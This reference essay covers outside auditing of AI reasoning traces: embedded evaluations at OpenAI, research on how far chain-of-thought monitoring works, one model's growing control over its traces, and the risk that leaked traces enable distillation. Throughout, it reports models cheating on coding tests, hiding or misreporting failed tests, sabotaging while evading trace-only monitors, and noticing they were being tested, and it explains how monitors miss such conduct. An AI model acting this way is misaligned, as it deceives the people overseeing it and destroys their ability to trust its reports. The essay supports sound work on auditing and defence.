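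METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including anything OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let METR sample saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at training and test tasks, and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. Within the run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches as it learns more. The Hugging Face team had less freedom, because it could neither use the main model nor choose its own transcripts. But OpenAI has confined the first phase to a single run, so METR cannot follow a problem into other runs or into everyday internal use. METR had also recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring, and the two organisations have provisionally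 agreed on another test.

Goodfire's researchers will instead analyse the internal activity of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. The method could eventually complement trace reading, because it may reveal things a model never writes down. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

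### Whether the pilots honour the pledge

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Other researchers were more critical. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. If an OpenAI employee approaches an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, unless the company has already approved that employee.

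Tomek Korbak, first author on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI later fired him and two colleagues who also worked on safety, and the three said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. After the November announcement, Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots and the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilots fell short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI had presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a different set of commitments, without mentioning the pledge.

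OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, choosing those that mattered most for assessing its safety claims. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request a company confirmation, a formal statement that something the company's staff told an auditor is true.

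The critics are right about the pledge. A senior researcher at OpenAI would not normally need permission to talk to a colleague, and six weeks with selected materials is not an employee's access in any ordinary sense. The restriction on conversations matters even for an auditor who mainly wants to read traces. The Hugging Face team needed to ask staff how they had assembled the transcripts before it could judge what was missing. An auditor with access to Slack might similarly learn which incidents worried the staff, and so which records to request.

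OpenAI's point about standards has some merit, since METR first visited Anthropic only eight months earlier. But auditors have started to develop them. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for outside evaluations, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the terms of its pilot. The pilots also give auditors more than they had before. Apollo's team is twice the size of the Hugging Face team and has four months instead of six days, and Transluce can run models as well as read old transcripts.

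Other bodies have disclosed less about their access to raw reasoning. Charnock and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate". Their two examples of completed embedded assessments come from Anthropic and OpenAI. In its 2025 account of outside testing, OpenAI mentioned working with the British and American government institutes but did not say whether they could read traces.

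### The arrangements on the Five Safes

The on-site arrangements resemble the Census Bureau's physical enclaves, but AI companies have relied less on making the data safe beforehand. A census office strips out names before researchers arrive, whereas the Hugging Face team read unredacted transcripts and OpenAI removed sensitive details from the report afterwards. The table's data column therefore shows what the auditors could see, or will be able to see.

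| Arrangement | Projects | People | Data | Settings | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of GPT-5, 2025 | Tests for dangerous abilities and deception | Organisations under non-disclosure agreements | Early models, with raw traces for several testers | Access under OpenAI's security controls | OpenAI approved publications |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Test of agent monitoring | One METR employee, for three weeks | Part of the monitoring system | Inside Anthropic | METR published its findings |
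| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Seven questions about one incident | Three researchers, for six days | About 1,300 transcripts with raw traces | OpenAI's offices | Public report after redaction, with thirty verbatim passages of reasoning |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Selected models, raw traces and past transcripts | OpenAI's offices | Public report after redaction, with nothing on internal-only models |
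| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Search for subversion by models | Six people, for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI's offices | Two public reports after redaction |
| METR at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Search for misbehaviour in one training run | METR staff | Saved models, task records and monitoring alerts from that run | Secure area at OpenAI | Public findings after redaction |
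| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Monitoring and debugging of training | Goodfire researchers | Internal activity of models | Secure area at OpenAI | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

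## Deciding whether an audit needs the raw reasoning

Raw reasoning traces are hard to obtain and risky to hold, so an auditor should first find out whether material that is easier to get would answer the question. In a hypothetical audit, a company's coding agents produce 2,000,000 transcripts over three months of work on its own software, and the auditor asks how often the agents reasoned about hiding a failed test. The company could hand over only the agents' actions and final answers, add summaries of their reasoning, or let the auditor read the raw traces too.

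### What each kind of record would reveal

With the actions and answers, the auditor would have every edit, command and test result. A script could find the runs that ended with a failed or newly skipped test, then check whether the agent reported this in its answer. If it found 6,000 runs in which the agent claimed success and mentioned no failure, that figure would be worth publishing, and the auditor could get it without reading any reasoning.

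The script would not answer the auditor's question, though, because it would not distinguish deliberate concealment from mistakes. It would also miss any agent that considered hiding a failure and then reported it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a similar distinction. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without the reasoning trace. Subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor safety research, can look like an honest mistake.

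Summaries would help if they kept the admissions, but an auditor has little reason to assume they do, especially if the company trained its summariser to leave out certain content. The company could easily test this because it has both the raw traces and the summaries. It could take several hundred raw traces in which an agent wrote about hiding a failure and count how many of the summaries still mention it. If nearly all did, the auditor could work mostly from summaries and ask for only a few raw traces.

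Raw traces would let the auditor look for a motive in each of the 6,000 runs, and find agents that thought about hiding a failure but didn't. The auditor would first need a clear definition of what to flag, because an agent may try a shortcut and then undo it. In OpenAI's tests, monitors wrongly flagged some traces from GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, for such temporary hacks.

### How much the traces add

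The main evidence that traces reveal misbehaviour comes from a study with 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced. In each evaluation, one model does a task and another model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. Monitorability is how well the monitor can do this. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, explain how they established the right answers:

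- In some evaluations they changed one thing, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor had to detect whether the hint had influenced the answer.
- In others they chose mathematics and physics problems with few known solutions, and the monitor had to find one of those solutions in the trace.
- The rest had outcomes that gave the model away. Some coding tasks were impossible, for example, so a model whose tests all passed must have cheated.

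The researchers gave the monitor either the trace alone, the actions and answer alone, or all three. They scored it by multiplying the share of real cases it caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike simple accuracy, the score doesn't change just because one model cheats more often than another.

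The hint evaluations need an adjustment because a model might have picked the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose a model picks that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the hinted answers. The monitor gets the maximum detection score if it flags at least that share.

In almost every setting, monitors that read traces, even those that saw nothing else, did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer traces generally helped more. The results varied by subject, however, and monitors were very bad at detecting when a model had flattered a user by agreeing with them. Guan and colleagues used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have favoured OpenAI's models in comparisons with other companies'. They did not test summaries, and they left out Gemini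 and Claude models whose APIs returned only summaries.

A monitor with a high score can still give an auditor many false alarms. Suppose 2,000 of the 2,000,000 transcripts contain reasoning about hiding a failed test. A monitor that classifies 99% of those transcripts and 99% of the rest correctly would score 0.98. It would correctly flag 1,980 transcripts but also flag 19,980 that contain no such reasoning, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. The auditor would need people to check a sample of the flagged traces before publishing the monitor's count.

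Some of the monitor's clearest misses came in Flaky-tools, the evaluation closest to hiding a failed test. The model lacked information or working tools that it needed, and the monitor had to detect whether it lied about finishing the task. Some models lied without writing anything incriminating. Guan and colleagues suggest that the lie was so simple that the model probably did not need to reason about it. Marking a test as skipped is also simple, so an auditor who counts admissions in traces will probably undercount deliberate concealment, even if every trace is genuine and complete.

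Auditors should be careful about relying on one monitor that reads both the reasoning trace and the final response. During training, OpenAI found a few cases in which text in the model's final response had caused its monitors to make mistakes. An auditor could guard against this by having a second monitor read the trace without the response, and looking closely at cases where the two monitors' results differ.

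### When the trace gives the wrong reason

A trace is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Guan and colleagues argue that monitoring does not usually require faithful traces. A trace can omit most of a model's computation and still contain an admission that a test had failed, which is enough for an auditor who only wants to count admissions. But an auditor who wants to report why the agents acted has to consider whether the trace is faithful, because the reason it gives may have had little to do with the decision.

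In a recent OpenAI test, GPT-6 Astra had to predict a diagnosis from a patient's symptoms and medical data. Some prompts also included the patient's own opinion, which the researchers had set to match the correct diagnosis. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but its traces gave what looked like an independent medical argument, so the monitor struggled to detect the influence. Astra did worse on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, even when OpenAI compared traces of similar length. However, Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so an auditor who read only the traces would have missed useful evidence.

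An agent in the invented audit might write that Test 17 is out of date and then remove it. That could be its real reason, or it might have judged the test out of date only because the test was failing. Reading the trace more carefully won't settle this. The auditor would need to run the agent many times on the same program, with Test 17 failing in some runs and passing in others, and compare how often the agent removes it.

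Requiring a model to reason in writing does not guarantee a faithful trace either. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring failed on some questions where two small models gave a hinted answer only when they could write a trace first. This is evidence that such failures don't always come from a model settling on an answer internally and then writing a justification for it.

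Auditors can at least check whether a trace makes sense. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate legibility, meaning whether a person could follow the trace, and coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Low ratings would give an auditor reason not to rely on a set of traces, but high ratings would be less informative, since a convincing but false medical argument could score well on both.

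### Whether models can control their traces

A dishonest model could easily mislead an auditor if it could control what it wrote in its trace, but in March 2026 this risk looked remote. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The 13 models OpenAI tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them they were being monitored raised the rate only slightly.

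By September the problem no longer looked remote. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra was asked about a historical figure and told to think about anything else. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has even stronger control over its reasoning, which went unnoticed at first because the test did not exist when Google released the model.

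These tests measure whether a model can control its trace when asked to, and a model with that ability may never use it to deceive anyone. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. When a task needed written reasoning, that reasoning stayed visible. But Astra didn't need written reasoning to answer the history question, and an agent might not need it to skip a test.

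OpenAI then instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it. Astra evaded trace-only monitors much more often than Sol did, but it almost never evaded a sensitive monitor, built for the test, that could also see its actions. Auditors who obtain raw traces should therefore insist on seeing the accompanying actions.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in early September 2026, researchers noticed that it seemed to do less of its thinking in writing. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, said Astra appeared to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. Press reports suggested that the cause was a new design called a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do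 more computation before each one.

Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They thought that if OpenAI made the technique normal, other companies might take it further until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the press reports by saying he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". According to Fortune, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, shared this worry about other companies and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) notes that Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to measure monitorability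 and publish the results. OpenAI did publish its results. It says that it is quite confident the design did not cause Astra's greater control over its traces, and that it put no significant direct pressure on the traces in training.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) then conceded much of the critics' case. He wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on traces was "progressively diminishing" for three reasons: models can do more without writing out their reasoning, they are better at manipulating that reasoning, and it is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI has to supervise in training. He hopes that researchers can reverse some of the decline, and expects that AI companies will have to slow down when they cannot monitor their models well enough. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, said some people had read too much into the design, but called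 it alarming that OpenAI's main method of checking its models was becoming less reliable.

Greenblatt was right about the behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra could do many more tasks without a reasoning trace than earlier models could. It cited tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that models could now manage tasks about ten times as long this way, measured by how long a person would take. The cause is less certain, but even if the looped design contributed, banning it would probably not solve the problem, because better training of ordinary models has a similar effect.

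OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined how well models perform without a reasoning trace and how well they can control one. Models with lower perplexity, which are better at predicting text before any reasoning training, could do more without writing out their reasoning. Some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their traces. OpenAI concluded that traces would become harder to monitor as models became more intelligent, but warned that both measures were imperfect substitutes for monitorability itself.

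The effect of reinforcement learning is still puzzling. In the March study it cut one small open model's control over its traces by more than a factor of ten, whereas Astra's control rose during training. The link with perplexity is better supported. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence that models better at predicting text consistently do more without a trace. Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep improving prediction, so they are unlikely to stop for the sake of auditors. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in the UK institute's own tests.

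### What an audit of traces is still worth

An admission such as "nobody will look" is still good evidence, but failing to find one becomes weaker evidence as models improve. Astra's traces are shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, which explains most of the drop in its scores. When OpenAI compared traces of similar length, the gap in scores between the two models mostly closed for longer traces.

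Models may also describe the same behaviour in different words. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to describe its cheating as getting around the rule, while Astra often described the same thing as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate. But an auditor who searched the 2,000,000 transcripts for words such as "hide" and "cheat" would find fewer cases after the company switched from Sol to Astra, even if the agents behaved no better.

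Comparisons between models therefore need care. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real coding tasks in simulation, and its monitor raised 73 serious flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. Part of that fall could be due to Astra revealing less in its traces, but most of it is probably a real improvement, because the serious flags were for actions such as deleting data or disabling a monitor, which are visible without reading the traces. A fall in the number of agents that wrote about hiding a test would be much weaker evidence of improvement. An auditor who reports such a fall should also report which models wrote the traces, how long the traces were and how many were empty.

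Auditors also need to know how the company trained its models. In a small Google experiment, which Cheng quotes from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, training acted directly on the traces. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, while signs of cheating in its solutions became more common. OpenAI has accidentally graded some models' traces. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at Redwood Research thought OpenAI's follow-up work removed about 80% of the resulting worry. An auditor could use a company's training records to check whether similar pressure had made a set of traces look cleaner than the model's behaviour.

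OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the Astra results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond traces. One such method is to question the model afterwards. When Guan and colleagues asked models whether they had done "something sketchy", monitors learned more from the new traces than from the new answers. For this, auditors would need access to the model as well as its old transcripts, and the Hugging Face team did not have that access for the main model. Pachocki also recommends activation monitoring, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in the numbers inside the network. Auditors would need deeper access to the model for this, and a way to check that the monitor works.

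Researchers may also be able to make traces more informative again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards a model when its trace helps predict its output. This training improved monitorability in all three test models whose traces the team had deliberately made less informative. It may not work as well on a model like Astra, but companies could try it. In the meantime, auditors can measure the monitorability of the models they are auditing. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of their datasets and the scoring code, so an auditor could run the tests before deciding how much weight to give the traces.

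### Which questions justify raw traces

An auditor should ask for raw traces when the audit question depends on what an agent knew, intended or considered, and the agent's actions fit more than one explanation. If the question is only about what the agent did, its actions and answers are enough. Traces cannot answer a question about everything the agent might have been thinking, because they leave out anything it never wrote down.

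Apollo Research's tests of Astra needed evidence from both the model's behaviour and its reasoning traces. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, but the traces showed that at one high reasoning setting it recognised that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples. Partly for that reason, Apollo did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour as strong evidence of good alignment.

The table applies the rule to questions an auditor might ask about the coding agents.

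| Audit question | What to request |
|---|---|
| How often did agents claim success after a test failed? | Actions and answers |
| Did any agent delete data or switch off a monitor? | Actions |
| Do summaries keep admissions of cheating? | Summaries and raw traces from the same runs |
| How often did agents write about hiding a failed test? | Raw traces |
| Did an agent that reported success know that a test had failed? | Raw traces with actions |
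| Did the failure cause the agent to remove a test? | Repeated runs with the test failing and passing; traces only as supporting evidence |
| How many agents hid a failure deliberately, including those that wrote nothing about it? | Traces give only a partial count; experiments and activation monitoring might improve the estimate |

The hypothetical audit justifies access to raw traces, though the auditor need not read all 2,000,000. The auditor should report the share of transcripts in which an agent wrote about hiding a failed test. The traces don't support a claim about the share of agents that wanted to hide one.

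## Setting access tiers by what a leak would cost

A company that agrees to let an auditor read raw reasoning traces still has to decide how closely to guard them. Census offices set their access tiers mainly by how easily a record could identify someone. A leaked trace can do several other kinds of damage, much of it to people outside the company that held it.

### What a leak could expose

Besides reasoning worth copying, traces may contain the developer's hidden instructions to the model, safety policies and private details, as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov point out in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026). In the hypothetical audit of 2,000,000 transcripts, a leak could expose five kinds of material:

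- Reasoning that a rival could train on. A trace shows how the agent split up a hard task, tested its guesses and recovered from mistakes. The company could lose sales to a cheaper imitation, and the public could suffer if the imitation lacks the original's safeguards against misuse.
- Personal data. An agent repairing the billing program might copy a customer's name and unpaid balance into its trace while working out why a test fails. A leak would harm that customer, who had no say in the audit and probably doesn't know the trace exists.
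- Dangerous technical detail. An agent that finds a security flaw may write out how to exploit it before anyone has fixed it, which puts everyone who runs the software at risk. A trace that describes the company's monitors could also help an attacker avoid them.
- Unreleased products and methods. The company could lose its lead over competitors, and a business partner might find its own plans made public. Nobody has to steal anything for this to happen. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, mention the concern that an auditor who works with several AI companies may carry information from one to another.
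- The auditor's secret test questions. Here the danger is that the company sees them. Models often restate a question as they reason, so the traces from an auditor's own tests can give away the test. If the company trains on those records, its next model may pass without behaving any better, which harms everyone who relies on the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to work in test environments that the company cannot observe.

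A single leaked sentence can expose a customer or a security flaw, but a rival needs a whole set of traces to train a model.

### How many traces a rival would need

The best-known evidence on this is *s1*, a paper from early 2025. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had a Google model write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They picked 1,000 questions that were difficult, varied and cleanly presented, then trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model to imitate their traces and answers. The training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, and the retrained one solved 15.

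The choice of traces mattered more than the number. With 1,000 random traces, the model solved 11 problems. With 1,000 hand-picked traces it solved 15, and with all 59,000 it solved 16. A random sample leaked from an audit would therefore be less useful to a rival than the same number of hand-picked traces, though someone who stole the whole archive could select the best ones themselves. Traces of failed attempts might be useful too, since only 53.6% of the answers in the hand-picked set were correct.

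Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason from its original training text, and that the 1,000 traces only activated that ability. If so, a small leak would be most useful to a developer with a capable model that has not yet learned to reason at length. The leading AI companies passed that stage long ago and would probably learn little from another 1,000 traces about competition mathematics.

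Coding agents produce a different kind of record, and even fewer of these can be enough to train a model. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 78 complete agent transcripts from software development and research, including the reasoning, actions and results. It scored 73.5% on a test of agent work, compared with 45.1% for GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model. The transcripts averaged 42,400 tokens, so the full set came to about 3.3 million. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) used fewer than 1,000 transcripts to train a model to write apps for the HarmonyOS operating system. After training, 61.31% of its programs compiled, a reported improvement of 43.34%. The team's software picked out the passages where an agent made an important decision, even in runs that had gone badly overall.

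Both teams prepared their examples very carefully, so a thief would probably need more than 78 stolen transcripts to get a similar result. But 78 is only about one in 25,600 of the transcripts in the hypothetical audit, so a company would have good reason not to let even 1% of the archive leave its control.

### What distillers have tried to take

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three campaigns targeted Claude's strongest skills, especially reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write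 it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's actual reasoning traces. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its attributions rest largely on account and network data that outsiders cannot check.

The 16 million exchanges with Claude cannot be compared directly with the 1,000 traces in the s1 experiment, because an exchange is not the same as a raw trace. Still, the size of the campaigns suggests that a developer trying to keep up with the best models wants far more than 1,000 examples. How much a developer gains also depends on the skill being copied. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that a small amount of data can help enormously where a developer has not yet built its own training methods. Traces that show a new ability may therefore need more protection than traces of routine bug fixes.

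OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active from early July 2026, that got models to reproduce their hidden reasoning. The operators manipulated their interactions with the models rather than breaking OpenAI's encryption. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI blamed parts of the campaign on people associated with Moonshot AI but offered no hard evidence.

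Anthropic and OpenAI have since made hidden reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract earlier reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. As extraction through public access gets harder, copies held by auditors become more tempting targets.

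Researchers disagree about how much the exact wording of a trace is worth. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presents protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety. In the experiment behind this, which O'Shei summarises, models trained on exact traces did better at coding and defensive security work than models trained on high-level summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that data easily available from current APIs could improve a model's reasoning as much as full hidden traces, if the distiller then used reinforcement learning.

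Both results may be right. OpenAI compared traces with summaries alone, whereas Javaheri and colleagues let the distiller use anything the API revealed, and the amount of later training may also have differed. Zhang and colleagues give another reason to doubt that hiding traces protects much. They trained a small Llama model on reasoning reconstructed from the answers and summaries of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, and its score on a mathematics test rose from 42.1% to 52.4%. Training on traces from DeepSeek's R1 instead, which anyone can run, raised the score to 59.6%. Neither training helped the model on a coding test.

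Exact traces from the strongest models probably have some extra value, particularly for skills that open-weight models lack. That justifies strict control over large collections, but it is a much weaker reason to stop an auditor from quoting a few sentences.

### How little a few quotations give away

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists reasoning traces among the most urgent routes for distillation. It also notes that the result depends partly on how many outputs the distiller obtains, so it is possible to estimate roughly how much a quotation gives away.

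Suppose the auditor in the hypothetical audit publishes ten passages of 100 tokens each, or 1,000 tokens in all. The s1 training set, at 4.7 million tokens, was 4,700 times as large as that, and the LIMI set was about 3,300 times as large. Five auditors each publishing four such reports a year would need 235 years to release as many tokens as the s1 set contained. At the same length per passage, the thirty passages in the report on the Hugging Face break-in would total 3,000 tokens and be just as harmless.

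A single complete transcript of LIMI's average length would contain 42 times as much text as the ten passages together, and would show how the agent carried out a task from start to finish. The Hugging Face team had more than enough transcripts to train a model, so OpenAI had a sound reason to keep the reading at its own offices.

The arithmetic holds only if every token is equally useful. The CodeArts team's filtering shows that a model learns much more from some passages than from others, and a rival's engineers could also learn a new method by reading one well-chosen paragraph, without training a model on it. Reviewers of quotations should therefore look for such ideas as well as count words. Counting words also doesn't prevent leaks of personal data or security flaws, because a ten-word passage can contain a name or a password.

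### Whether auditors would spoil the traces

Auditors could do damage without leaking anything. If a report embarrasses a company, the easiest response may be to train the next model to write traces that look more innocent. The agents could then keep hiding failed tests without revealing it in their traces. In the Google experiment, training on traces similarly left more of the cheating unmentioned.

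Keeping the transcripts confidential reduces the pressure on a company to make its agents' reasoning look good, because the public never sees the most embarrassing passages. Some pressure remains if the audit's figures are published. If the audit finds that agents wrote about hiding a failed test in 0.1% of transcripts, customers and investors will expect a lower figure next year. The company can lower it by making the agents more honest or by training them not to write about what they hide, and it would get the same credit for either.

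The auditor could also delay publication until the company has finished training its next model. But the findings could still influence training, because the company needs to hear about serious problems straight away and will train another model after that one. Meanwhile, the public would not have the findings about agents already in use. A delay of a few weeks to let the company fix a security flaw is reasonable, but a delay long enough to protect the traces would make the audit much less useful.

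A ban on training against the findings deals with the problem more directly. The company would promise not to use the auditor's results, flagged transcripts or search methods to reward or penalise the wording of traces. It could still correct the behaviour, for example by changing the test system to count a skipped test as a failure, or by rewarding agents whose final answers report failures accurately.

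The auditor could check the promise against the company's training records and measure the next model's monitorability with evaluations the company has not seen. If agents skip as many tests as before but mention it much less often in their traces, the traces have probably become less informative.

The worry is a good reason to attach conditions to an audit, but not to refuse one. Companies already read their own models' traces and may feel the same temptation when the results look bad. Giving an outsider access to the training records makes it harder for a company to give in to that temptation unnoticed.

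### Earlier schemes for tiered access

Proposals for tiered access to AI systems are older than hidden reasoning. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) six months before o1 came out. The document cites a suggestion from GovAI, a research organisation, that a "research API should have different access tiers based on trust". NTIA thought that access should depend on the question being investigated. Inputs and outputs might be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully, but some commenters thought that assessing how someone could misuse a stolen language model would require much more access. NTIA also warned that researchers could face claims for breach of contract or copyright, a risk that an auditor's agreement with the company should cover.

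Trust alone is a poor basis for setting an access tier, because a trusted auditor can forget a rule or lose a laptop as easily as anyone else.

Asimov's Addendum would instead sort readers by what they need. Businesses that use AI for critical work would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get auditable records of decisions. O'Shei also wants paying users to see the reasoning, because it often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong and could let someone stop it before it does damage. Losing that warning is a real drawback of secrecy, but the distillers in Anthropic's account posed as ordinary customers, so a tier open to every business would be very hard to protect.

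Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, and loosely estimate the costs. The paper has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and not all of them endorse every claim.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can see or do | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
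| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a model and read its reasoning traces; see a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already feasible |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | See samples of training and testing logs and internal safety documents; interview staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Inspect all models, detailed logs, training data and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
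| 4, very high | Continuous | Use tamper-evident records and make surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues place reasoning traces at the lowest level, treating them as basic evidence for any serious audit even though companies guard them closely. At this level, the traces come mainly from tests that auditors run themselves. The hypothetical audit concerns work the agents have already done, so it is closer to the second level, where auditors see samples of logs but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

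The levels measure the strength of the audit, not the harm from a leak, so they do not settle how to protect a particular transcript. The two tend to rise together, since an auditor who sees more can be more certain but could also leak more. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive information with only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement.

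### Five tiers for reasoning traces

The tiers below are this reference's own synthesis of the census ladder, the earlier proposals and the access AI companies have granted so far. No company has adopted these tiers. A transcript belongs in the tier its most harmful content requires, even if the rest is harmless.

| Tier | Content | Reader | Setting | Permitted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Published statistics | Rates, sample sizes, methods, trace lengths and quotations that reviewers have cleared | Anyone | Anywhere | No restrictions |
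| 2. Practice traces | Artificial traces in the same format as the real ones, or traces of harmless tasks from open-weight models | Auditors and researchers developing their methods | Their own computers | Code, results and examples |
| 3. Test traces | Raw traces from an auditor's own tests of a released model | Vetted auditors under contract | A secure connection to the model, with the tests hidden from the company | Findings and short quotations after review; no bulk copies |
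| 4. Working records | Raw traces and actions from the company's everyday use of released models | Named auditors who have passed background checks | A data enclave | Statistics and a few short quotations, all after output checking |
| 5. Records of unreleased models | Historical traces from training, testing or internal use, including security incidents | A small named team with limits on working for rivals | A supervised room | Checked statistics and paraphrases; quotations only where a finding depends on the wording |

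An auditor can use practice traces to write and debug its search software before running it on real records, as OpenSAFELY's researchers do with invented patient data. Practice traces cannot answer the audit question, because the motives of invented agents are not evidence about the motives of real ones.

Tiers 3 and 4 differ mainly in whose information the traces contain. An auditor that writes its own test can invent the customers and leave out anything dangerous. Working records come from agents that may have read real customers' files, employees' messages and the code of an unfinished product. Nobody can reliably remove all of this from free text in advance, so protection depends more on the enclave and the review of outputs.

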